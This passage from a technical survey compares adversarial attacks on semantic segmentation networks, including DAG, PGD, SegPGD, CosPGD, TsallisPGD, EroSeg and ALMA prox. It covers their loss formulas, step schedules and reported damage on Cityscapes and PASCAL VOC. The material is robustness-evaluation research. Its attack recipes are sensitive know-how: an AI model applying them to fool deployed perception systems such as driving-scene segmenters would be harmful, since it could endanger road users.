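2. For each of these pixels, compute the gradient of the target class's logit minus the true class's logit, and add up the gradients.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.
4. Add the result to the image.

DAG stops when the active set is empty or after 200 steps. In the toy example, this rule would end the attack after the second step, before the third could change pixel A's prediction back to road.

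DAG also differs from PGD in that it scales the gradient instead of taking its sign, so most values change by less than 0.5 per step on a scale from 0 to 255. It has no perturbation budget and relies on small steps and early stopping to keep the change invisible. The resulting change is small on average. Xie and colleagues measured the root-mean-square length of the colour change per pixel at 0.0025 to 0.0030, with each colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255 would give 0.054, roughly twenty times as much. But a small average doesn't limit how much any single value can change, so a DAG result is not directly comparable with a PGD result at a fixed budget.

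Xie and colleagues tested DAG on PASCAL VOC, not on road scenes, and left background pixels out of the attack. DAG lowered the mIoU of a fully convolutional network from 65.49% to 4.09% in an average of 54 steps, and the mIoU of a smaller one from 48.04% to 3.98% in an average of 32. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, the larger network still scored 65.47%, so the damage depends on the exact spatial pattern, not the amount of noise.

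Gu and colleagues object that when an attack ignores pixels the network already misclassifies, those pixels can become correct again. DAG recomputes the set of active pixels at every step, so it resumes attacking any such pixel, but it then has to cause the same error twice. Gu and colleagues' own attack shifts the weight between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels as it runs, and in their tests it was faster and more damaging than DAG.

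### What plain PGD does to undefended networks

Gu and colleagues also tested plain PGD, with a budget of 8/255, on two undefended networks with 2017 designs, PSPNet and DeepLabV3. The scores are mIoU in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 73.82 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
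| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 76.64 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| DeepLabV3, PASCAL VOC | 77.36 | 4.36 | 3.46 | 3.05 | 2.85 |

PSPNet's score on Cityscapes falls by 73 points in the first ten steps and by another 0.69 in the next ninety. After ten steps, both networks score far below the fixed prediction that Cordts and colleagues used as a baseline.

These figures are best read as historical baselines, which show that standard convolutional networks of that generation had practically no resistance to a white-box attack at 8/255. They are of little use for ranking attacks, because any competent iterative method brings the network's score close to zero. Differences between attacks become visible on adversarially trained networks, at smaller budgets, or under a stricter definition of success.

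The 99% rule of Rony and colleagues is one such definition. Under this rule, iterative FGSM typically needed a perturbation as large as the entire colour range for some standard networks, while their own optimiser needed less than 1/255 of that range. For robustness tests with a fixed limit on perturbation size, Croce and colleagues have since replaced plain PGD with an ensemble of three attacks that maximise different losses.

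## Why does plain PGD waste effort, and how do newer attacks correct it?

Cross-entropy keeps rising for a pixel long after its label has changed, so plain PGD can raise the average loss without making any more labels wrong. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the pixel's loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but the label map doesn't change. Most newer attacks keep the PGD loop and change only the loss, so that pixels with wrong labels count for less.

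### How cross-entropy divides the gradient

Croce and colleagues write each pixel's contribution to the image gradient as the rate at which the loss changes with the pixel's logits, multiplied by the rate at which those logits change with the colour values. The network determines the second rate, so a new loss can alter only the first. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class.

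For three pixels with p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the derivatives are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The network classifies the first correctly with high confidence, is close to changing its label for the second, and already misclassifies the third. The third pixel therefore contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as the first, although of these two only the first still needs changing.

This still holds when the logits of the other classes are included. Croce and colleagues show that the squared length of the gradient over all K logits lies between K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p), and both bounds grow as p falls. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the gradient's length is at least 1.02 for the fooled pixel and at most 0.33 for the confident one.

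The imbalance gets worse as the attack succeeds. If 60 of 100 pixels are fooled at p = 0.01 and 40 are still correct at p = 0.9, the fooled pixels supply 94% of the summed derivatives. This does no harm when the same change to the image increases the loss at every pixel, as it does for many pixels because they share features. But when different pixels need opposite changes, the fooled ones usually determine the sign of the step.

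When Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, wrongly labelled pixels accounted for most of the total loss. They therefore measure an attack's progress by the share of wrong pixels, not by the loss. This distinction is unnecessary for a classifier, which has a single label, because a higher loss makes an error on that label more likely.

### SegPGD: a weight that depends on the step

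SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, divides the pixels at every step into those that the network currently labels correctly and those that it labels wrongly. It then weights the two sums differently:

loss = (1/N) · [(1 − λ) · sum over correct pixels of CE + λ · sum over wrong pixels of CE],

λ = (t − 1) / 2T,

where t is the current step, T the total number of steps and CE the cross-entropy. In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the sixth and 0.45 at the tenth. The attack starts with the correct pixels alone and ends by treating all pixels almost equally.

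If λ stays at 0 throughout, roughly as in Xie and colleagues' DAG, a pixel that has barely crossed the decision boundary can become correct again. Gu and colleagues found that constant values of λ between 0 and 0.5 do not reliably help either, because once most of the image is fooled, a low weight on the fooled pixels lets some of them recover. The linear schedule did better than the constants, and logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

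Gu and colleagues also offer a convergence analysis, which is most convincing for the first step. Pixels that the network mislabels on the clean image usually stay wrong under a small change, so the attack loses little by ignoring them and can focus the gradient on pixels that are still labelled correctly. This explains why a one-step version of SegPGD did more damage than FGSM. For later steps, the analysis is more a plausible account than a proof, but their measurements support it, since SegPGD had fooled more pixels than PGD at the same number of steps.

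However, the schedule brings the original problem back at the end. At the last of 100 steps, λ is 0.495, so in the image with 60 fooled and 40 correct pixels, the fooled ones again supply about 94% of the summed derivatives.

### CosPGD: a weight that follows the prediction

SegPGD also changes a pixel's weight abruptly. At the first step, a pixel that is only just correct has a weight of 1, and one that is only just wrong has a weight of 0. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace this switch with a continuous measure of how well the prediction agrees with the label. They treat the predicted probabilities as a vector and take the cosine of its angle to the label vector, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This gives

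w = p / √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

loss = sum over pixels of w · CE,

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. The weight is 1 if the network is certain of the true class and 0 if it is certain of another. With only two classes, the three example pixels get weights of 0.994, 0.707 and 0.010. If a fooled pixel drifts back towards its true label, its weight rises again by itself, so CosPGD needs no schedule.

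The published update takes the gradient of the whole product, including the weight. For two classes, that product is largest when p is about 0.4 and falls towards zero as p decreases further. An attack that followed the formula literally would therefore hold a fooled pixel slightly past the decision boundary instead of driving it further. An implementation that holds the weight fixed within each step keeps pushing the pixel away from the boundary, though very weakly.

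Agnihotri and colleagues prove that CosPGD's weight changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction. This does not make the steps smooth, because each step still uses only the sign of the gradient. They therefore also tracked the gradient through 100 steps against DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC. It changed direction between steps less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. SegPGD's gradient changed by increasing amounts as the attack went on, which could make it oscillate.

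After 100 steps with a budget of 8/255, plain PGD lowered the network's mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. The gap between the attacks depends on the set-up, since Gu and colleagues had lowered their own DeepLabV3's mIoU to 2.85% using plain PGD with the same budget, step size and number of steps.

In one example image, PGD and SegPGD made the network give most pixels the label of an object that was in the scene, so the labels were wrong almost everywhere except on that object. CosPGD changed the labels on that object too, to a third class.

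CosPGD's weight also made short attacks more informative. After three steps, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps on, DeepLabV3 looked more robust. CosPGD ranked DeepLabV3 as more robust from the start.

For a targeted attack, the weight becomes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target, so pixels that already match the target count least. The same idea works for optical flow, the estimation of how each pixel moves between two video frames. SegPGD does not work for optical flow because a motion estimate is never simply right or wrong.

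### Masked and Jensen-Shannon losses

Croce and colleagues tried both a hard and a soft correction. Their masked cross-entropy removes wrong pixels altogether:

loss = sum over pixels of m · CE, with m = 1 if the current label is correct and 0 otherwise.

A loss that counts only the correctly classified pixels is SegPGD with λ fixed at 0. Gu and colleagues warned against this setting, and Croce and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that pixels already fooled will return to their correct class. Suppose one pixel is barely misclassified, another is barely correct, and a change in colour moves them in opposite directions. Fooling the second then returns the first to its correct class. The next step works on the first and may restore the second.

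The mask also interferes with Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when the loss stops rising. A pixel's loss drops out of the masked sum when its label changes, so a successful step can lower the sum and be mistaken for a failed one. Croce and colleagues solve this by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient.

A balanced version divides each pixel's masked loss by the number of training pixels in its true class. If a training set had 20 road pixels for every pedestrian pixel, one pedestrian pixel would count as much as 20 road pixels. This version lowers mIoU more than the unbalanced one but lowers pixel accuracy less.

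Their soft correction uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It takes the midpoint between the predicted distribution and the label, measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that midpoint, and averages the two values. As the label puts all its probability on one class, the result depends only on p:

loss = ½ · [ln(2 / (1 + p)) + p · ln(2p / (1 + p)) + (1 − p) · ln 2].

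It runs from 0 at p = 1 to ln 2, or 0.69, at p = 0, so no single pixel can dominate the total. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit has size

½ · p · (1 − p) · ln((1 + p) / p),

which is largest near p = 0.32 and vanishes as p approaches 0. Fooled pixels lose influence gradually, without a mask. Croce and colleagues point out that this would be a bad property when attacking or training a classifier, where a confidently wrong prediction would yield almost no gradient to change it.

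They suspect that the better loss depends on the budget. With a large budget, most fooled pixels are far past the boundary and rarely recover, so the attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many fooled pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack still needs to give them some weight. Their results partly support this. Across 18 combinations of network and budget, masked cross-entropy was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 and Jensen-Shannon in 7, and the masked loss had its clearest leads at larger budgets. But the masked loss also won at the small budget of 0.25/255 on an undefended PASCAL VOC network, where it left 71.2% of the pixels correct.

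### TsallisPGD: moving the focus during the attack

Each of these losses settles in advance how a pixel's influence depends on its probability. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, make it adjustable with a single number, q. They use the Tsallis cross-entropy,

loss = (1 − p^(1 − q)) / (1 − q),

which approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), compared with −1/p for cross-entropy, so each pixel's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^(1 − q).

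At q = 0, the multiplier is p itself, and the derivatives for the three example pixels become 0.09, 0.25 and 0.0099. The loss is then 1 − p. Summed over the image, it equals the expected number of wrong labels if the network drew each pixel's label at random from its predicted probabilities, which is much closer to the attacker's aim than cross-entropy is. At q = −2, the multiplier is p³, and the derivatives are 0.0729, 0.0625 and about 0.000001. The fooled pixel now has almost no influence, and the confident pixel has slightly more than the borderline one.

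The value of q determines which pixels have the most influence. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit has size p^(1 − q) · (1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (1 − q)/p = 1/(1 − p), so the maximum is at

p = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

Matyasko and colleagues derive this peak from a lower bound on the gradient over all logits, but it is exact for the gradient with respect to the true class's logit alone. The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2 and at 0.5 for q = 0, and it approaches 0 as q approaches 1.

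In initial tests on adversarially trained networks, none of six fixed values of q was consistently best. On one Cityscapes network at 0.25/255, q = −2 gave the lowest pixel accuracy, but q = 0 gave the lowest mIoU. Combining the results of several values did more damage than any single value, which suggests that different values cause errors at different pixels.

TsallisPGD therefore changes q linearly during the attack. The researchers compared six schedules on validation images and chose the one from −2 to 1. In a 300-step attack, q reaches 0 after about 200 steps. Until then, pixels whose true class has a probability of at least 0.5 have the most influence, so the attack spends most of its steps on pixels it has not yet fooled. The last 100 steps shift influence towards fooled pixels, as SegPGD also does near the end, and finish with ordinary cross-entropy.

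### EroSeg: spreading from the uncertain pixels

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* recommends the opposite order. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with correctly classified pixels that the network is unsure about, many of them near object edges or in complex textures, and then spreads to confident ones. The paper argues that a segmentation network uses context to correct individual labels, so an attack should first make it mislabel the uncertain pixels and then let those errors spread.

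The loss includes only correct pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold τ, which rises with the step t:

τ = 1 − (1 − 0.8) · e^(−0.8t).

EroSeg also weights foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3. This suits PASCAL VOC, which has a catch-all background class, but none of the 19 scored classes in Cityscapes is a catch-all background.

The threshold starts at 0.8 and rises to 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and 0.996 after five. From then on, the only correct pixels EroSeg leaves out are those with a cross-entropy derivative below 0.004, so it becomes almost the same as masked cross-entropy with a foreground weight. The gradual spread can therefore matter only in the first few steps.

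As evidence for this idea, the paper reports that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 achieved very little, which it attributes to those pixels being stable. But the cross-entropy loss may be just as responsible, because its derivative is close to 0 when p is close to 1, leaving the attack almost no gradient to follow.

At every length from 3 to 50 steps, EroSeg left a lower mIoU than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, an attack based on image regions and class prototypes. By the tenth step, EroSeg had reduced mIoU to below 3%. The comparison covered two networks on PASCAL VOC, with no road scenes, and did not include the masked or Jensen-Shannon loss. Its PGD baseline also seems weak, because ten steps left an undefended DeepLabV3 with 8.60% mIoU, while Gu and colleagues measured 4.36% on theirs.

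### The losses side by side

The next table gives the size of the derivative with respect to the true class's logit for the three example pixels. The borderline pixel is still classified correctly, and EroSeg's foreground weight is left out. The CosPGD values are for two classes, with the weight held fixed within the step. Only the proportions within a row matter, because PGD uses the sign of the gradient.

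| Loss | Confident, p = 0.9 | Borderline, p = 0.5 | Fooled, p = 0.01 | Fooled pixel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 62% |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.051 | 0.253 | 0.490 | 62% |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.354 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.137 | 0.023 | 12% |
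| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.0099 | 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.0729 | 0.0625 | 0.000001 | under 0.001% |
| EroSeg, threshold at 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the corrections favour borderline pixels. Even Tsallis at q = −2, which is meant to favour confident pixels, gives borderline ones almost as much influence, so its disagreement with EroSeg about which pixels to attack first is smaller than it sounds. Neither paper tests the other's attack, so the question has not yet been settled by experiment.

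The derivative of each of these losses still contains the factor 1 − p, so a pixel predicted with extreme confidence, such as p = 0.9999, contributes almost no gradient. The same effect made CRF-RNN look robust to untargeted attacks.

### Which loss does the most damage?

An attack's result depends on its optimiser as well as its loss, and the first broad comparison varied both at once. Croce and colleagues attacked an undefended UPerNet, a recent convolutional design, on PASCAL VOC with 300 steps and a budget of 0.5/255. CosPGD left 46.9% of the pixels correct, SegPGD 43.0%, Jensen-Shannon 36.7% and masked cross-entropy 33.2%. But CosPGD and SegPGD used plain PGD with a fixed step size, while the other two used Auto-PGD with a shrinking budget. This schedule allows twice the permitted budget for the first 30% of the steps, one and a half times for the next 30%, and the budget itself for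 the remaining 40%, projecting the perturbation back each time the budget shrinks. The comparison also used an earlier version of the CosPGD weight, computed with a sigmoid instead of softmax.

Matyasko and colleagues ran all the losses with the same optimiser, including the shrinking budget. On one of Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained networks at 12/255, CosPGD left an accuracy of 34.6%, down from 56.6% in the earlier comparison, and SegPGD left 35.9%, down from 45.3%. SegPGD's formula was the same in both studies, so its nine-point gain probably comes from the optimiser. Much of the older losses' apparent weakness was therefore not due to the losses themselves.

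The new comparison covered seven networks, two of them undefended, at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Every attack took 300 steps from one random start. The table shows the pixel accuracy left after each attack on the two undefended networks, a PSPNet for Cityscapes and a PSPNet for PASCAL VOC. Without an attack, they label 95.3% and 91.9% of pixels correctly, respectively. The table also gives each attack's average rank across all 21 settings, on a scale from 1 (most damaging) to 6.

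| Loss | Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | Cityscapes, 0.5/255 | Cityscapes, 1/255 | VOC, 0.25/255 | VOC, 1/255 | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.1% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 48.1% | 13.2% | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 14.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 36.5% | 1.1% | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 0.7% | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 33.7% | 0.2% | 2.81 | 2.57 |
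| Masked cross-entropy | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.1% | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 1.38 | 1.57 |

Cross-entropy is clearly the worst choice of loss, and not only because it is slow. On Cityscapes, doubling the perturbation budget from 0.5/255 to 1/255 lowered its result by only 1.4 points. On PASCAL VOC, it left 13.2% of the pixels correctly classified at a budget where two other losses left 0.1%. After 300 steps, the attack seems to be stuck on pixels that the network already misclassifies.

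TsallisPGD has the best average rank, and it was best or tied for best in 16 of 21 settings on accuracy and in 13 on mIoU. Its lead comes mostly from PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, which together make up 15 of the settings. The older losses are competitive on road scenes. Masked cross-entropy left fewer correct pixels than TsallisPGD in three of the six Cityscapes settings, tied in two and did worse in one. TsallisPGD never had the lowest mIoU outright in a Cityscapes setting, while CosPGD had the lowest in two, both on an adversarially trained PSPNet. On ADE20K, CosPGD also narrowly beat TsallisPGD on mIoU in one setting, and SegPGD did so in another, by 7.5% to 7.6%.

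Average ranks don't show how small many of these gaps are, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10. When Croce and colleagues repeated their attacks on one network with three random seeds, pixel accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points. The newer comparison used single runs, so it can't separate losses that differ by less than that. For a test on Cityscapes, masked cross-entropy is at least as well supported as TsallisPGD, and it is simpler.

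The differences on undefended networks also appear at budgets below 1/255, which matter little in practice because an ordinary image file cannot store changes that small. At 1/255, even cross-entropy left the Cityscapes network with only 3.9% of its pixels correct. The choice of loss has more effect on the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks. At 12/255, one of them had 53.1% of its pixels correct under cross-entropy and 30.7% under TsallisPGD.

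## Do attacks on segmentation succeed more often than attacks on classification?

Xu, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack against urban scene segmentation for autonomous vehicles*, present an iterative projected-gradient attack that fools several segmentation networks on Cityscapes. In the abstract, they credit it with a "remarkably higher attacking successful rate" and much smaller perturbations, but they do not say there what they compared it with, how they defined success or what the rate was. They mention only segmentation networks in that sentence, so they most likely mean that the attack beats earlier attacks on the same kind of network, and the claim is not evidence about classifiers.

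Most researchers who mention both tasks call segmentation the harder target. Xie et al. say this is because an attack has to deal with orders of magnitude more targets. Gu et al. and Matyasko et al. point out that it has to change the labels of all pixels at once. But Matyasko et al. also write that strong attacks leave segmentation networks as vulnerable as classifiers. Both statements can be true, because a perturbation can be hard to find and still be very small.

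### Why more labels make the goal harder

Within a single network, changing every label never takes a smaller budget than changing one. In the two-pixel network from the section on building attacks, an attack on pixel A alone changes its label to car with a budget of just over 3.3, by raising both input values. An attack on pixel B alone takes just over 5, raising the first value and lowering the second. Changing both labels with the same perturbation takes more than 6.25, because the two changes require moving the second value in opposite directions. These three budgets would be the same for a classifier, which assigns only one label per image.

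However, the number of labels alone does not determine how long an attack takes. Xie and colleagues also attacked object detectors, which classify candidate boxes instead of pixels, and found them harder to attack than segmentation networks. On average, their attack, DAG, needed more steps for detection than for segmentation with smaller backbones (47 against 32), but fewer with the VGG backbone (41 against 54). They suspect detectors are harder to attack because an image has many more possible boxes than pixels, but DAG attacked at most about 3,000 boxes in a typical image, compared with tens of thousands of pixels.

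An attack with a harder goal can still succeed on most images. DAG tries to mislabel every object pixel, and after 200 steps it had failed to do so on fewer than 1% of images. It ignored background pixels, which probably explains why mIoU stopped falling at about 4%. PASCAL VOC has 21 classes including the background, so the background alone can contribute up to 4.8 points.

### How small a perturbation is enough

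Rony and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of an image's scored pixels wrong. In their formulation, an attack on a classifier has one condition to meet, whereas an attack on a full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million. For each pixel, their attack, ALMA prox, computes

r = (logit of the true class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

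which is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. For a road pixel with logits of 2.0 for road, 0.7 for car and 0.1 for pedestrian, r is 1.3/1.9, or 0.68. Because of the division, r stays the same if all the logits double.

The attack takes 500 steps, each with four parts:

1. Compute r for every pixel and set aside those that resist most. The attack sets aside none at the first step and 1% at the last, which matches the 99% rule.
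2. Give each remaining pixel a penalty that grows with r, and multiply it by a weight for that pixel. The weight can rise while the label is still correct and fall once it is wrong.
3. Change the image in the direction that lowers the total penalty.
4. Choose a cap and clip every colour change to it. A lower cap makes the perturbation smaller but undoes more of the previous change, so the attack looks for the best compromise.

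PGD needs a perturbation budget set in advance, so Rony and colleagues ran it at 13 budgets per image, narrowing the range each time, to find the smallest one that works. They also adapted PDPGD, a classification attack that minimises the perturbation directly. The table gives the median perturbation on Cityscapes, in units of 1/255, for DeepLabV3+ and for SegFormer, a transformer network. The chosen map is their smoothed picture of a typical street.

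| Attack | DeepLabV3+, any wrong label | DeepLabV3+, chosen map | SegFormer, any wrong label | SegFormer, chosen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 40 steps | 255 | 3.49 | 255 | 1.87 |
| PGD with a logit-based loss, 40 steps | 17.75 | 8.37 | 84.22 | 3.98 |
| DAG, larger step size | 6.30 | 11.34 | 8.83 | 9.82 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 14.51 | 1.39 | 19.26 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

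Rony and colleagues record a failed attack as 255, so a median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images. ALMA prox completely fooled DeepLabV3+ on every image with a perturbation of less than 0.55/255, but someone who tested the network only with cross-entropy PGD would conclude that it is almost impossible to fool completely. Under the 99% rule, DAG succeeded on about 75% of images at a budget of 8/255 and needed 24/255 to succeed on 99% of them.

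These results contradict the early impression of robustness. ALMA prox reduced DeepLabV3+ to 2.1% mIoU at 0.55/255, whereas the earlier untargeted iterative attack by Arnab and colleagues left PSPNet with 40.2% at 1/255. The networks and image sizes differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

The true minimum may be even lower, since finding a perturbation that works doesn't rule out a smaller one. Croce and colleagues adapted their attacks to the same task and report that these beat ALMA prox by a large margin on adversarially trained networks.

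However, saving the attacked images in an ordinary file format would round away most of ALMA prox's untargeted perturbations, and Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces valid 8-bit images. The figures therefore show how sensitive the networks are but don't establish how small a usable perturbation can be.

Attacking a segmentation network takes more computation than attacking a classifier. According to Rony and colleagues, recent attacks on classifiers take up to a few seconds per image, while attacks on larger segmentation networks take tens or even hundreds of seconds. Shortening the runs to save time can make the attack fail. When Rony and colleagues replaced each 40-step run of PGD with four 10-step runs from different starting points, cross-entropy PGD failed to produce the chosen map on practically every Cityscapes image. Restarts can help against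 classifiers, but they did not make up for the shorter runs in this test.

### One attack, several success rates

Suppose a segmentation attack makes 90% of the pixels wrong in every test image, so its pixel success rate is 90%. Its success rate by image is 0% if success requires 99% wrong pixels, and 100% if any changed label counts. An attack that makes a classifier mislabel 90% of images also scores 90%, but it leaves one image in ten correctly classified, whereas the segmentation attack causes errors in every image.

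The pixel rate also includes mistakes the network made before the attack. This is harmless when comparing two attacks on the same network, because both start from the same errors, but it can mislead when the networks or datasets differ.

Arnab and colleagues correct for differences in clean accuracy by dividing the IoU under attack by the clean IoU, a method they adapted from work on classifiers. This can change which network ranks as more robust. Under their untargeted iterative attack on Cityscapes at 8/255, FCN8 scored 5.8% mIoU and ENet 5.7%, but ENet kept 10.7% of its clean score and FCN8 only 9.3%.

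The next table applies the same correction to pixel accuracy. The first two rows use TsallisPGD results from Matyasko and colleagues. The last two come from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024), which combined ten attacks. The relative loss is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| Network and pixels counted | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong after | Relative loss |
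|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 95.3% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Adversarially trained UPerNet, ADE20K, 4/255 | 70.5% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarially trained PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, 8/255, all pixels | 79.26% | 39.25% | 60.75% | 50.5% |
| Same PSPNet, object pixels only | 40.59% | 8.15% | 91.85% | 79.9% |

The correction hardly changes the apparent success rate for the accurate Cityscapes network. It cuts the rate by more than half on ADE20K, because the network had mislabelled 29.5% of the pixels before the attack.

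The two PASCAL VOC rows have the same network and budget and differ only in which pixels are counted. The attacks look far more successful when background pixels are excluded. Croce and colleagues argue for including them, since a real attacker would not confine the changes to objects. On Cityscapes, large areas of road and buildings can similarly dominate a rate calculated over pixels.

An average over pixels can also hide errors on small objects. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack, even in networks that are robust on large ones, so an attack can have a low success rate per pixel but a high one per pedestrian.

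The attacker's goal also affects the result. For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, ALMA prox needed almost five times the perturbation to produce a chosen label map of a street, compared with producing any wrong labels. On PASCAL VOC, the chosen map was slightly easier, with a median perturbation of 0.25/255 against 0.32/255 for any wrong labels. Rony and colleagues used an all-background map there, and because background is the most frequent class, many pixels already had the target label.

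### Are segmentation networks as vulnerable as classifiers?

Matyasko and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues for the claim that segmentation networks are as vulnerable as classifiers. In their main experiments, however, Gu and colleagues attacked the segmentation networks PSPNet and DeepLabV3, and Matyasko and colleagues also tested only segmentation networks. The claim is therefore an interpretation of how badly segmentation networks perform under strong attacks, not the result of a comparison with classifiers.

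The opposite belief, that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers, has a similarly weak basis. Matyasko and colleagues trace it to early work such as that of Arnab and colleagues, who used "inherent robustness" to recommend some segmentation networks over others. Arnab and colleagues also compared their findings with published results on classifiers, on questions such as whether larger networks are more robust, but the classifier results came from other people's experiments. Mao and colleagues made the claim explicitly, and their evidence was that the gradient shrank as they attacked more pixels of a segmentation network.

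*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) argues that segmentation networks should be as vulnerable as classifiers because they typically use a classifier as their backbone. Some evidence suggests that networks with the same backbone share weaknesses. When Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a VGG-based detector and added them to the input of a VGG-based segmentation network, the segmentation network's mIoU fell from 54.87% to 43.06%. Perturbations from a detector with a different backbone lowered it only to 51.94%.

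Networks that share a weakness can still differ in how vulnerable they are. Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks, for example, were far less effective against FCN than against three other networks with the same backbone.

The strongest evidence that attacks succeed as often on segmentation as on classification is that undefended segmentation networks can fail completely. Halmosi and colleagues attacked each image with ten methods at a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. The methods were ALMA prox, DAG with two step sizes, PDPGD, four attacks from Croce and colleagues, and two of their own. On Cityscapes, the pixel accuracy of both PSPNet and DeepLabV3 fell from about 93% to 0.00%.

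At that point, the definition of success no longer matters, because the pixel rate and the rate under the 99% rule are both close to 100%. An average accuracy that rounds to 0.00% is below 0.005%, so at most about one image in 200 can have more than 1% of its pixels correct. No attack on a classifier can do noticeably better, so undefended segmentation networks are not safe at this budget. But if an undefended classifier's accuracy also drops to zero, the tie doesn't show which network would fail first at a smaller budget.

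The following results for adversarially trained networks don't show which task is more robust, because they come from different metrics, data and attacks. The classifiers that Croce and Hein tested kept 54.00% accuracy on average under Auto-PGD, measured as the share of images classified correctly. A UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained on PASCAL VOC kept 71.7% pixel accuracy at 8/255 under their combined attack, but only 34.6% mIoU, which measures overlap. Segmentation therefore seems more robust than classification when judged by pixel accuracy, but less robust when judged by mIoU.

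### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use the same backbone, training data and perturbation budget for both attacks, and give them enough steps and equally difficult goals. Shelhamer and colleagues rewrote a classifier so that it returns a grid of predictions for a large image, and such a network could be used for this test. An attacker could first target one cell of the grid, which amounts to attacking the classifier on one patch, and then target all the cells together, so that any difference in success would come from the number of labels.

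A fair comparison would require that the attacker can change the same part of the image in both cases. A full-size Cityscapes image has about 41 times as many colour values as AlexNet's 227 × 227 pixel input. If the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues held here, the difference in size alone would let an attacker shift a score about six times as far. Limited receptive fields would reduce this advantage, but comparing a small photograph with a full street scene would still mix the effect of the task with that of image size.

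The data pose a similar problem because nearly every Cityscapes image contains road, buildings and cars, which leaves no obvious single label for a classifier to predict. Labelling small patches by the class at their centre would give both networks the same task. The test would then have to use only patches that both networks label correctly before the attack, or divide by clean accuracy, to avoid counting earlier mistakes as successful attacks.

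A fair comparison would run each attack until additional steps no longer help, even if one network then needs more steps than the other. Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes with plain PGD and left it with 28.79% mIoU after ten steps but 3.95% after a hundred. A ten-step test could therefore make segmentation look much more robust than it is, even if ten steps were enough for a classifier. Each network should also be tested with several kinds of attack, because Halmosi and colleagues found that different networks are often vulnerable to different attacks. Testing a classifier with one method and a segmentation network with ten would make the classifier look more robust by comparison.

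Finally, the test should cover a range of budgets or look for the smallest successful perturbation, since a single large budget may reduce both networks' accuracy to zero. It should report separate results for changing one label, half of the labels and 99% of them. These results would show whether segmentation is harder to attack in general or only when the attacker tries to change almost every label.

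None of the studies discussed here meets these conditions, although *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) attacks both kinds of network on medical images. It tests the classifier InceptionV3 and, separately, uses DAG to attack three segmentation networks. Two of the segmentation networks scored 86.1% and 86.2% on clean images, but one was 21% more robust to perturbations computed on other models. For both tasks, the paper concludes that accuracy on clean images is not enough to choose a network. Its results cannot show which task is more vulnerable to attack, because the tasks and architectures differ.

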